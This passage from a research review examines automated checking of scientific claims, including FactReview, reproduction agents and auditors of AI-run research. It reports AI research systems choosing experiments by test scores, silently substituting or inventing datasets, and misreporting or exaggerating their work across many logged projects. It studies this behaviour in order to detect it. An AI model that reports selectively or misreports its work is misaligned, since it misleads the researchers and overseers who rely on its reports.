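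5. A completed run counts as evidence only if its dataset, metric and model match those in the claim. The result is then a pass, a fail or inconclusive.
6. Fixed rules turn the collected evidence into one of four statuses.

A claim is Supported if the evidence covers all of it. The two kinds of objection are Flawed, where the evidence demonstrates a contradiction or an error, and Questioned, where evidence backs a specific concern but part of the claim remains unresolved. If the evidence is insufficient for any of these labels, the claim is Unverified, which is a form of abstention.

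Suppose a paper reports 88% accuracy and a rerun gives 87%. If the paper reports that results vary by 1.5 points between runs, the rerun supports the claim. If neither the paper nor repeated runs show how much results vary, the gap may justify the label Questioned, but it doesn't demonstrate an error.

FactReview can label a claim Supported only if enough of the checks that apply to it find sufficient evidence. The lenient setting requires one check, the moderate setting two-thirds of them (rounded up) and the strict setting all of them. With four applicable checks, that means one, three or four. At every setting, a claim with an unresolved contradiction cannot be labeled Supported.

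### Two instructions and one prompt

Yue and colleagues give the example of a paper on urban scenes in which two different instructions produced identical prompts. A model gets the same input under both instructions, so comparing its answers can't show what the instructions do. Any difference in the results must come from chance or from something else that changed.

A reader can check this objection by printing the two prompts and comparing them, without training or running a model. The only standard needed to judge the result is that two conditions in a comparison have to differ.

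Rerunning the whole experiment would be a worse test, because some flaws do not show up in any rerun. The code would again send the same prompt twice, and the new results could match the published ones.

The identical prompts undermine only claims that depend on a difference between the two instructions. The published results may have come from a different version of the code. If there is reason to think so, Questioned would be a more accurate status than Flawed.

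### Whether a run tests the claim

The matching rule in the fifth step guards against a common mistake. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked four AI agents to reproduce one result from each of 100 machine-learning papers, and fixed every target in advance, including its configuration, metric and value. One target was an accuracy of 79.42% on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, using a particular image model and 16 training examples per class.

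In 46 of the 400 runs, the agent's main failure was running the wrong experiment. In another 38, it measured the wrong artifact. For seven papers, the released model's documentation or configuration file gave a different setting from the paper. Runs like these can produce a number that seems to contradict a correct paper.

Of the 327 runs that did not reproduce their target, only 76 ran the experiment faithfully and still missed the published value by too much. Even for these, Salunkhe and colleagues cannot tell an agent's error from ordinary variation between random seeds or hardware. A reviewer that objected to a paper whenever a reproduction failed would therefore raise many false objections.

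A run can also match the dataset, metric and model but test a different claim. This happened in a challenge to reproduce papers from the ICML 2026 conference, according to a comment on a post by ProCreations, a participant. A corollary in one paper covered a parameter value of exactly 2/3. One agent tested that value and declared the corollary false. Another tested four values between 0.1 and 0.5 and declared it true, dismissing a miss at 0.66 as slow convergence. According to the comment, 405 claims received both verdicts from different agents. The analysis is informal, but it shows why FactReview has to record a claim's conditions when extracting it. If the extracted text leaves out the value 2/3, a run that never tests it will look like a match.

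According to Salunkhe and colleagues, the organisers of the challenge re-verified every claimed falsification. Executable evidence did not spare them that work.

### Missed flaws in 300 papers

Yue and colleagues evaluated FactReview on 300 papers, mostly from machine learning, including 52 written by AI. Annotators assigned the same four statuses to 9,403 claims, labelling 4,033 as Supported, 3,050 as Flawed or Questioned, and 2,320 as Unverified. FactReview gave 79.2% of claims the right status, compared with 72.8% for Codex, which received the same verification instructions. The labels are open to dispute, since two annotators who independently labelled 500 claims agreed on only 82.6% of them.

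The table shows how three systems handled the claims that annotators considered problematic or sound. Some percentages are calculated from the published counts.

| System | Problematic claims marked Supported | Problematic claims objected to | Sound claims marked Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactReview | 6.8% | 76.4% | 77.6% |
| Codex | 15.3% | 70.6% | 81.7% |
| Claude Code | 16.8% | 68.9% | 80.4% |

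Yue and colleagues call the first of these rates false support. It measures missed flaws, and a system could reduce it to zero by never marking a claim as Supported. FactReview marked 261 fewer problematic claims as Supported than Codex did. It objected to 177 more of them and marked 84 more as Unverified. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from finding more problems and a third from abstaining more often.

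False objections are not counted separately in these figures. Of the 4,033 sound claims, FactReview did not mark 903 (22%) as Supported, and Codex did not mark 738 (18%). Some of these claims received an objection, and others were Unverified, which is also the status of any claim the system never extracted. The rate of false objections is therefore at most 22% for FactReview and 18% for Codex, and either system could have the lower rate.

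More direct evidence comes from ten master's and PhD students who had reviewed papers before and who judged findings that were not in a human reviewer's report. They judged each finding twice, first by comparing it with the paper and then after seeing the system's evidence. A finding counted as accepted only if both judgements were positive. The students did not know which system had produced it.

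The students accepted 84.6% of FactReview's additional findings and 72.9% of Codex's. This suggests that FactReview made fewer false objections, though the rejection rate is only a rough measure of these. The students also rejected findings they could not resolve, and they may have accepted some that were plausible but wrong, as readers did in the highlighting experiments.

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested *PaperDoctor*, a similar system that attaches evidence and a suggested change to every finding, by asking graduate students to judge 1,299 findings about 30 of their own unpublished drafts. Authors know their own work better than a student reviewer does. The students agreed that 70.6% of the problems were real. They rejected 25% of the findings that PaperDoctor had marked as errors and 18% of those it had marked as warnings, so the findings with the more confident label were not more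 reliable.

The type of check made a larger difference. Authors rejected 27% of findings from the surface checks on writing, figures and citations, and 11% of findings from the checks on theory, earlier work and experimental design. They accepted 81% of the comments on experimental design and 42% of those on figures. Lin and colleagues point out that models still misread crowded figures and that much of figure design is a matter of choice. If authors rejected comments mainly because they were reluctant to admit serious problems, one would expect them to reject more comments on the experiments than on the figures.

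### What the evidence and the fixed rules contributed

FactReview and Codex differ in many ways, so comparing them does not show what the checks contributed. To measure that, Yue and colleagues compared FactReview with a single call to the same model, which extracted the claims and assigned their statuses directly. On 60 papers with GPT-5.5, the single call marked 30.2% of the problematic claims as Supported and objected to 45.1%, while FactReview marked 7.2% as Supported and objected to 77.0%. The share of sound claims marked Supported was nearly the same (77.3% for the single call and 78.1% for FactReview). Results with Claude Opus 5.0 were similar.

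Yue and colleagues also tested the last step by giving a language model the claims, the evidence and the complete decision rules, and letting it assign the statuses instead of the program. False support rose from 6.8% to 12.4%, and the share of flaws found fell from 76.4% to 71.3%. But the model also marked more sound claims as Supported (80.9% versus 77.6%). It approved about 133 more sound claims and 171 more problematic ones than the program did. These results fit Guo and colleagues' advice to let a program apply decisive evidence.

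By default, FactReview chooses its checks according to the paper's claims. When Yue and colleagues added checks for secondary claims, the share of flaws found rose by 1.3 percentage points, but the share of sound claims marked Supported fell by 1.5 points. The total budget stayed the same, so the additional checks may have left less time for the others.

Reruns could not have contributed much to the overall result. Yue and colleagues studied execution on 28 papers with code, and only eight of them produced a run that matched a claim and counted as evidence. Without execution, false support rose from 6.5% to 8.0%, which means about eight more of the 510 problematic claims in the 28 papers passed as sound. Removing the literature checks reduced the share of flaws found by more than removing execution did. One likely reason is that a literature search can produce evidence even when a paper's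 code does not run.

The average also understates how much a rerun helps when it works. If the problematic claims were spread evenly over the 28 papers, about 146 would be in the eight papers with usable runs. Eight claims out of 146 is more than five percentage points, compared with 1.5 for all 28 papers. This is only a rough indication because so few claims are involved.

### Why most reruns produced no evidence

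Papers dropped out at every stage, even after repairs. For nine of the 28, FactReview could not obtain what the experiment needed or set up the software. Five more never completed an experiment. Three completed one but did not produce the required metric, and another three produced a result under conditions that did not match the claim.

Of the 56 runs FactReview had planned, 24 gave usable evidence without any repair. Three rounds of repairs added seven, four and one more, for a total of 36. All 36 came from the same eight papers.

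Lin and colleagues ran into similar obstacles on 40 papers that had released code and data. PaperDoctor wrote an average of 14.5 rerun plans per paper, but 47% of the plans never led to a command, most often because the repository lacked instructions for running the experiment. Of the plans that ran, 38.5% passed. Success depended heavily on how much of the original work the run had to repeat.

| What the plan repeats | Passed | Error |
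|---|---|---|
| Training a model | 11.3% | 58.5% |
| Running a trained model | 39.0% | 38.2% |
| Statistical analysis | 48.9% | 21.4% |

The remaining runs received a warning, for example because the result only partly matched. PaperDoctor uses the label "error" both for runs that fail and for numbers that disagree with the paper, so these rates do not show how many published results were wrong. FactReview's rules distinguish a crash, which is an obstacle to checking the claim, from a matched run with a different result, which may be evidence against the claim.

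The obstacles also depend on the field. Among the blocked plans, 65.2% of those for social-science papers lacked some of the code, usually the analysis scripts behind the paper's figures, and 46.2% of those for natural-science papers required laboratory work. Of the 167 plans for papers from ICML, a machine-learning conference, 132 ran, but only 19 matched the published number. Of the 86 plans for AI-written papers, only 18 ran, and 13 of those matched.

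Missing material makes reproduction harder for capable agents too. In the test by Salunkhe and colleagues, the strongest agent reproduced 41% of targets when papers came with code, data and trained models, 27% without the trained models, and 12% without the code. Without the code, another agent did slightly better, at 15%. The researchers did not test models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so stronger agents might do better. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing allowance on average, so computing power was not the main limit.

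A good agent can overcome many of the technical problems when the original code and data exist. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports that Claude Code got 93.4% of its tasks right despite missing software and file paths that worked only on the original researchers' computers. Both agents in the study also recognised all ten tasks that lacked the necessary data or code. But *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026) reports that agents in that field often left out part of the procedure or departed from the paper's method, problems that getting the code to run would not fix.

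FactReview's model calls cost an average of $3.20 per paper, with literature checks taking the largest share at $1.17. For the 14 papers with at least one completed experiment, the total averaged $14.40 per paper, including $10.30 for computing. Eight of these papers had usable evidence, so computing cost about $18 for each paper with usable evidence, excluding attempts on papers where no experiment finished. Reviewers can choose which experiments to run and set a budget. In May 2026, the project's public code, DEFENSE-SEU's *FactReview*, had execution switched off by default.

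### The timed study

The ten students also reviewed 36 of the papers, with three different students reviewing each one. One had FactReview's report, one had a report from Codex, and one worked without help. Review time was measured from opening the paper to submitting the review, so it included reading the report and checking its evidence. Adjudicators who did not know which help a reviewer had received counted the known issues each review identified. The last column shows the average time divided by the average number of issues.

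| Help | Issues found per paper | Minutes per paper | Minutes per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactReview report | 9.4 | 24.8 | 2.6 |
| Codex report | 7.1 | 33.7 | 4.7 |
| None | 5.6 | 95.6 | 17.1 |

With FactReview, student reviewers found 68% more issues than without help and took 74% less time. In the earlier experiment with 29 developers, starting from an AI review saved no time because the developers had to check whether its comments were right. The students also had to check FactReview's evidence, but there may be more time to save when reviewing a paper, since an unaided reviewer has to read all of it and look up related work.

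The systems prepared their reports before the clock started. This is reasonable for measuring human effort, but the times leave out how long a reviewer would wait for a result, especially if experiments have to run first. This omission matters less when comparing FactReview with Codex, because both reports were ready in advance. FactReview led Codex by 2.3 issues and about nine minutes per paper.

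The list of known issues may have favoured FactReview, because its own pipeline proposed the candidate claims, which annotators then checked, corrected and supplemented. Unaided reviewers got no credit for finding a real problem with a claim that neither the pipeline nor the annotators had listed. A separate exercise partly tests for this bias. Adjudicators pooled the claims that students and FactReview had extracted independently and removed invalid ones without knowing where they came from. FactReview had found 88.1% of the pooled claims, and the average student 68.3%. FactReview therefore seems to be better than the average student at listing claims even when its own list is not the standard, but this does not show that it is equally good at finding flaws in them.

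In the figures for the 300 papers, the same bias could inflate FactReview's 76.4%, because a system that extracts more of the listed claims has more chances to identify their flaws. But such a system also has more chances to mark a flawed claim as Supported, because claims it does not extract count as Unverified. The seeded list therefore does not explain FactReview's low rate of false support, unless the pipeline also influenced the annotators' judgements of the claims.

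Ten students is a small sample, and experienced reviewers might need less time or find more without help. The students left 53.6% of claims unverified when they worked on their own. FactReview gave a definite status to more than two-thirds of those, but it agreed with the students on only 61.5% of all the claims both had extracted.

The study compared reviewing time and the number of known issues found, so it did not penalize reviewers for copying false objections from the report, even though these could take up the paper's authors' time.

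## Which flaws in experiments resist runnable checks

A rerun can reproduce a paper's numbers without revealing the flaw behind them, as with the two instructions that produced identical prompts. Other flaws are not visible in the paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested how well a language model detects four flaws in AI-run research, first from the paper alone and then with the logs and code.

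### Four flaws, with and without the logs

The projects came from Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that plan experiments, run them and write a paper about the results. Luo and colleagues invented a task for them, classifying sequences of coloured shapes, so that the underlying models could not have seen it in training. The four flaws were choosing easy benchmarks, leaking test data into training, reporting whichever metric looks best, and running several experiments but reporting only the one that did best on the test data.

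For each flaw, Luo and colleagues assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. Some flaws, such as leakage and metric misuse, were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers inserted them into existing projects. Gemini 2.5 Flash then classified each project as having the flaw or not, using instructions for spotting that flaw and reading the files without running anything. In the table, each arrow goes from the figure for the paper alone to the figure for the paper with logs and code.

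| Flaw | Accuracy | Recall | Over-rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | 45.5% → 80.0% | 47% → 83% | 56% → 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% → 73.5% | 42% → 76% | 44% → 29% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% → 70.0% | 32% → 67% | 25% → 27% |
| Benchmark choice | 57.5% → 72.5% | 67% → 87% | 52% → 42% |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%, so the paper alone was of little use. The comparison may be unfair for leakage, because Luo and colleagues inserted leaks by changing the code and the logs, and they do not mention changing the paper. If the paper stayed the same, nobody could have found the leak by reading it.

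Even with the logs and code, the model made many false objections. If only 10% of projects had each flaw and the error rates stayed the same, about 30% of its objections about leakage and 19% of those about benchmark choice would be correct. A script that counts shared items would probably have settled most of the leakage cases, because the code was available. No script could show that the chosen datasets were too easy, since that depends on which datasets a fair researcher would have picked.

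### Newer models as auditors

No one seems to have published an exact repetition with stronger models by late 2026, but two related studies used newer models. In *RIDAR*, Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026) had 17 AI researchers mark research integrity violations in the logs of 60 AI-run projects. One model read each log in segments and proposed violations, citing the lines that supported them. A second model checked the proposals and searched for omissions, while a program confirmed that the cited lines were valid. The system found 83% of the violations the experts had marked, and 87% of its findings matched a marked violation.

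This task is harder than answering yes or no about a named flaw, so auditors have probably improved considerably. Without the search for omissions, recall was only 39%, although precision was slightly higher at 93%. Siow and colleagues did not test auditors with the paper alone, so their results do not show how much the logs contributed.

In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model could detect altered claims with and without the complete record of the research. They took 50 claims from a report by their own AI research system and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. GPT-5.6-Sol identified the altered claims with an F1 score of 0.965 when it had the record and 0.268 when it had only the report (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so the model probably flagged very few without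 the record.

These were favourable conditions, because each altered claim contradicted something in the record. The auditors did worse on logs from other research systems, where the evidence was harder to find. One report had dropped a warning that the same data had been used both to choose and to evaluate the model. All three auditors missed the omission, because the evidence was spread over separate experiments.

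Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour to find planted errors in a paper. The four who had the research record and an AI assistant submitted 33 findings, 14 of which matched a planted error. The four who had only the paper and code submitted 21, one of which matched. The study is small, and its design does not separate the effect of the record from that of the assistant.

A reviewer can sometimes find a flaw using only the paper. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026), several models read a gesture-recognition study that reported near-perfect accuracy. From the text alone, they recognised that the same people probably appeared in both the training and the test data. This is a single case, but it suggests that a reader can find leakage without logs if the paper includes enough detail about how the researchers split the data.

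### Sorting flaws by what a check needs

The table sorts flaws by what someone would need in order to check them, starting with the easiest. The ordering is an inference from the available studies, none of which tested it directly.

| What a check needs | Example of a flaw | Example of a check | What someone must still judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data and code | Test items also occur in the training data | Count the shared items | What counts as the same item |
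| Costly reruns | The new method's lead is due to chance or to a poorly tuned baseline | Retrain both methods several times with equal tuning | Which settings to try, and how large a lead matters |
| A full history of runs | The paper reports the best of many attempts | Compare the paper with every logged run | Whether there was a good reason to drop a run |
| An agreed standard | The benchmark does not measure the ability in question | Remove the information the task should require and score the model again | Whether a benchmark that passes measures the ability |
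| Work that nobody did | A control experiment is missing | Search the paper, code and logs for it | Whether the claim needs that experiment |

A single objection can need several kinds of check. A short script may confirm that two methods received different amounts of tuning, but only rerunning the experiments can show whether this affected the result.

### What a check on data and code can miss

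The checks that take the fewest resources to run are very reliable within a narrow range. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) turned 74 correct scientific programs into small research reports, each with a results file and a log, and planted a fault in a copy of each. In 49 copies, the files were inconsistent with one another. In the other 25, all the files contained the same wrong value, such as a result multiplied by 1,000.

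A program that traced every reported number to its source caught all 49 disagreements and raised no false alarms, but it caught none of the 25 consistent errors. A language model caught 23 of those, usually by working out the result from the code. The consistent errors were still testable, because Dong also reran the programs and compared their output with the reports. This check missed only four faults, whose values were so close to zero that the comparison was too lenient.

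In another experiment, Dong planted faults in 140 small tables of measurements. A program with rules taken from the tables' documentation caught 92 and raised no false alarms on 140 clean tables. The language model caught 65 and flagged four clean tables. Together they caught 112. The model missed all the shuffled values and duplicated rows, but it flagged an impossible value that no rule covered, an average radius of 1.6 picometres for three atoms whose radii differed by 135 picometres.

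Discrepancies between a paper and its code are harder to find. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collected 92 of them from bug reports and reproduction studies, and asked 22 models to list the discrepancies in each paper. The models read the files but did not run any code. The two best, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of the discrepancies.

False objections were less of a problem. Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked 224 discrepancies that models reported in 20 papers but that matched none of the documented ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was correct on 94% of its share, GPT-5 on 86%, and GPT-OSS-20B on 67%. Requiring a test for every discrepancy could therefore improve Gemini's precision only slightly, and it would not help the model find the discrepancies it missed.

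One paper describes multiplying a network's values by one learned quantity and shifting them by another, but its code first squeezes both quantities into the range from 0 to 1. A reviewer could demonstrate this in seconds by printing the quantities. To find out whether it affects the published results, someone would have to retrain the network without the extra step.

### When a check means training again

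Training results vary with the random seed, a number that sets, for example, a network's starting values. *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (2026) cites earlier work in which the choice of seed changed the reported results of language-processing networks.

Suppose accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and a paper reports a one-point lead from a single run of each method. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 points. If the methods were equally good, the new one would still lead by at least one point about 24% of the time. With eight runs of each method, the standard error of the difference drops to √(2/8), or 0.5 points. Properly testing a one-sentence objection that the lead is due to chance therefore takes 16 training runs.

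Poorly tuned baselines are also hard to prove with a runnable check. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) proposes that reviewers start from the code and lists baselines with different budgets among the defects to look for. A reviewer can find the budgets in the code, but has to tune the baseline to show that the difference mattered. If the baseline then beats the new method, the objection is right, but if it doesn't, the objection may still be right because the reviewer may have tried the wrong settings. Strictly requiring evidence would therefore mean that only reviewers with enough computing power could raise many of these objections.

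### When the evidence lies in discarded runs

Rerunning an experiment can fail to reveal selective reporting. Suppose a team trains 20 equally good versions of a model whose scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best of the 20 will score about 1.9 points above the mean. If the team publishes that version with its seed, a rerun may give exactly the published score. New seeds would probably lower the score, but an honest team that got lucky with a single run would see a drop too. A reviewer can tell the two cases apart only with a record of the other 19 runs.

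Luo and colleagues tested the research systems themselves for selective reporting. They gave each system five finished experiments and recorded which one it picked as best. They then reversed the order of the test scores without changing the training and validation scores, which are the proper basis for the choice. Before the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 never picked the experiment with the worst training and validation scores. After the reversal, when that experiment had the best test score, the system picked it 49% of the time. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. The results show that both systems use test scores when they choose, but they can't show whether a particular paper reports a selected result.

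Luo and colleagues also put wrong labels in the test data to detect models that use those data during training. If 20% of the test labels are wrong, a model that has not seen them should not score much above 80%. The AI Scientist v2 reported at least 97% in four of 20 runs where the ceiling was 70% or 80%. It had not used the test data during training, but it had replaced the supplied data with its own or used only part of them, and it did not always disclose this in its papers. Agent Laboratory also invented a dataset in one run, but its score of 66% was below the 70% ceiling and would not have raised suspicion. Luo and colleagues discovered the substitution only by inspecting the work behind the paper.

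### When people dispute the standard

A runnable check can sometimes show that a benchmark does not measure what its name suggests. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites a study in which models got top scores on questions about chest X-rays without receiving the images. A high score on those questions is poor evidence that a model can read an X-ray. If scores had dropped sharply without the images, the benchmark would have passed this check, but specialists could still disagree about whether it reflects a radiologist's work.

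Experts also disagree about the design of experiments. For *Tampered ML* (2026), Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues took experiment plans from published machine-learning papers and had a model add one flaw to a copy of each, which produced 1,858 pairs. People with graduate training reviewed 210 pairs, mostly hard ones, and rejected or questioned 44 of the supposed flaws. In most of those 44, they agreed that the change altered the experiment but did not think the new version was clearly worse. They saw the change as a reasonable alternative, a trade-off, or a problem whose severity depended on unstated assumptions. Ebadian and colleagues note that settling some of these choices might require running both designs.

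The best models picked the sounder plan whichever plan came first in about 78% to 79% of pairs. Rating plans one at a time was harder. The best model gave the sounder plan the higher rating in only 68.8% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Some models mistook openness for rigour. One preferred a plan that leaked information about the answers because the plan disclosed the leak.

Conclusions that go beyond the data are another example. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) had GPT-4o-mini edit 133 accepted papers so that their results no longer supported their claims. In one paper, the model changed the claim that a method beat certain earlier systems to say that it "outperforms all existing models". In another, it lowered a score in a table so that the score no longer supported the conclusion. For comparison, other copies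 received harmless edits, such as a change from American to British spelling.

Twelve automatic reviewers then reviewed all the versions. On average, none became significantly more critical, commented more on soundness or gave lower scores after the faulty reasoning was added than after the harmless edits. The measures did detect the difference when Dycke and Gurevych added a comment about the flaw to some reviews and lowered their scores. However, the measures do not show whether individual reviews mentioned the error. The reviewers also used older models, such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, and newer ones may do better with obvious errors. *SoundnessBench* (2026) reports that models can detect severe planted inconsistencies but are still too lenient with subtler flaws that occur naturally.

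A program can catch some of these errors once someone has stated the claim precisely. Of the 54 claims that He and colleagues turned into tests and linked to evidence, their program found that 32 held and eight did not, and left 14 undecided. In two of the eight, the text of a published paper contradicted its own table, and the papers' authors confirmed both mistakes. Four others came from errors in converting papers into a form the program could read.

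Whether a test is fair depends on the wording of the claim. One paper claims that a certain measure predicts accuracy better than a rival does on four named datasets, and explicitly excludes a fifth. The rival does much better on the fifth, so a test that included every dataset in the table would raise a false objection. A reviewer cannot tell from the table whether the authors had a good reason to exclude the fifth.

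### When nobody did the work

A reviewer may object that a paper lacks a control experiment or a comparison with an obvious rival. A search of the paper, code and logs can support the claim that the experiment is missing, but someone still has to argue that it was needed.

The results of Baumgärtner and Gurevych illustrate this difference. Models were best at detecting steps that the paper describes and the code omits, because the paper lists what the code should contain. They were worst at detecting important steps in the code that the paper leaves out, since code always contains many details that a paper may reasonably omit. If nobody planned a control experiment, there is nothing in the paper or the code to show that it should exist.

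A reviewer could run an experiment that is missing from the paper, but that can amount to a new research project, and the result may support the paper. The objection could still have been reasonable, because the authors made the claim without that evidence. FactReview's status "Questioned" suits such an objection better than "Flawed".

### Whether the rule favours flaws that are easy to test

If reviewers may object only when they have a test, they have a reason to look for flaws that are easy to test. They might report every duplicated row but ignore a confounded comparison, in which two things changed and nobody can tell which caused the result. Training could strengthen this tendency. Deng and colleagues rewarded Arbiter mainly for rejections backed by a counterexample. That worked for contest programs, where every wrong program has a counterexample. A similar reward for reviewing research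 could teach a model to ignore design flaws.

The pairs in *Tampered ML* suggest how much a reviewer limited to runnable checks could miss. Confounded comparisons make up 20.5% of the planted flaws, and data leakage only 2.8%. These shares do not show how common the flaws are in real papers, because a model chose which flaws to plant and Ebadian and colleagues removed many pairs that were easy for other models.

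Dong's study of reported results allows a rough estimate of what a team would have lost by accepting only objections from the program that traced numbers to their sources. The team would have ignored the language model's objections to 23 of the 25 reports with consistent errors and to 12 of the 74 clean reports. The model had explained the fault correctly in 21 of the 23, and in eight of the 12 it had found a real defect that Dong had introduced by accident. The team would therefore have discarded 29 sound objections to avoid six unsound ones. Language models made these judgements, and the programs were small enough for the auditor to work out their results. The loss would have been much smaller if the team had also accepted reruns as evidence.

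Authors rejected a smaller share of PaperDoctor's findings on experimental design than of those from its surface checks, so objections to design are not necessarily less reliable.

### A separate channel for untested questions

A system can let reviewers raise untested objections without letting those objections automatically block the work. CrossAudit, the system Dong studied, labels a finding "verified" if code produced it and "raised" if it comes only from a model. A failed coded check always blocks the work. Each project decides whether a serious objection raised only by a model also blocks the work or goes to a person.

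Such a channel can produce many false objections. In Dong's test on scientific code, where the auditor saw no tests, eight readings together flagged 73% of the defective programs and 36% of the correct ones. There were 81 defective and 150 correct programs, so almost half of the flagged programs were correct according to the benchmark, although some of the benchmark's own tests are faulty. The auditor flagged 69% of the correct programs when the instructions described the whole scientific problem instead of the one step the program was supposed to carry out.

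To help people decide which questions to pursue, reviewers could state what evidence would settle each one and roughly how much work it would take to obtain. The author could then immediately answer the questions that need little work, and an editor could decide whether the others justify rerunning an experiment.

### Plans registered in advance

A plan written before the experiment can make selective reporting easier to check. If the plan names the main metric, the datasets and the number of runs, a reader can compare the paper with it. Dong decided beforehand that recall would count as levelling off if an eighth reading of the code added less than one percentage point. It added 1.93 points, so Dong could not report that recall had levelled off.

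*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) applies preregistration to studies that use language models to label data, where researchers could pick whichever model gives the result they want. In one experiment, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were written by people or AI. Chatbots were not yet widely available, so a finding that AI wrote a substantial share of them had to be wrong. The paper proposes registering the analysis for the next model to be released, which the researcher cannot have tried. A reader can then compare the plan's date with the model's release date.

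Registering a plan does not fix a bad benchmark. Authors also sometimes have sound reasons to depart from their plan, and someone still has to judge those reasons. A team could even run its experiments before registering the plan, and only a trustworthy record of its earlier work would reveal this.

### Mandatory logs

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the logs and code of all AI-run research. AI systems can record their work automatically, so they could meet this requirement more easily than human researchers could. It would help most with selective reporting and undisclosed changes to the data.

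Reading the logs can take a long time. According to *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026), independent evaluators of an AI research system spent hours tracing its code and logs to work out what one experiment had actually optimised, which took almost as much effort as the original research. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) argues that logs are not enough without a link from each claim to its evidence. The warning that all three auditors missed in the study by Queen and colleagues supports this, since it was in the logs but nothing linked it to a claim.

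Complete logs also reveal too many problems for each to be grounds for rejection. Siow and colleagues ran their auditor on 300 further AI-run projects and found violations in 299 of them, with an average of 13 per project. More than half concerned misreported work or exaggerated contributions. A journal would have to decide which violations matter, and models may not apply that decision consistently. In *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), an auditor correctly marked a planted flaw as critical in 22 of 23 research records, but did not lower its score as far as the rules required. The paper recommends that the model only list its findings and a program calculate the verdict.

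Finally, logs can be altered or incomplete. Luo and colleagues edited logs to match the leaks they had inserted, and a dishonest author could edit them to hide a leak or a failed run. A journal that relies on logs therefore needs a record that authors cannot change, and some assurance that authors ran no unrecorded experiments.
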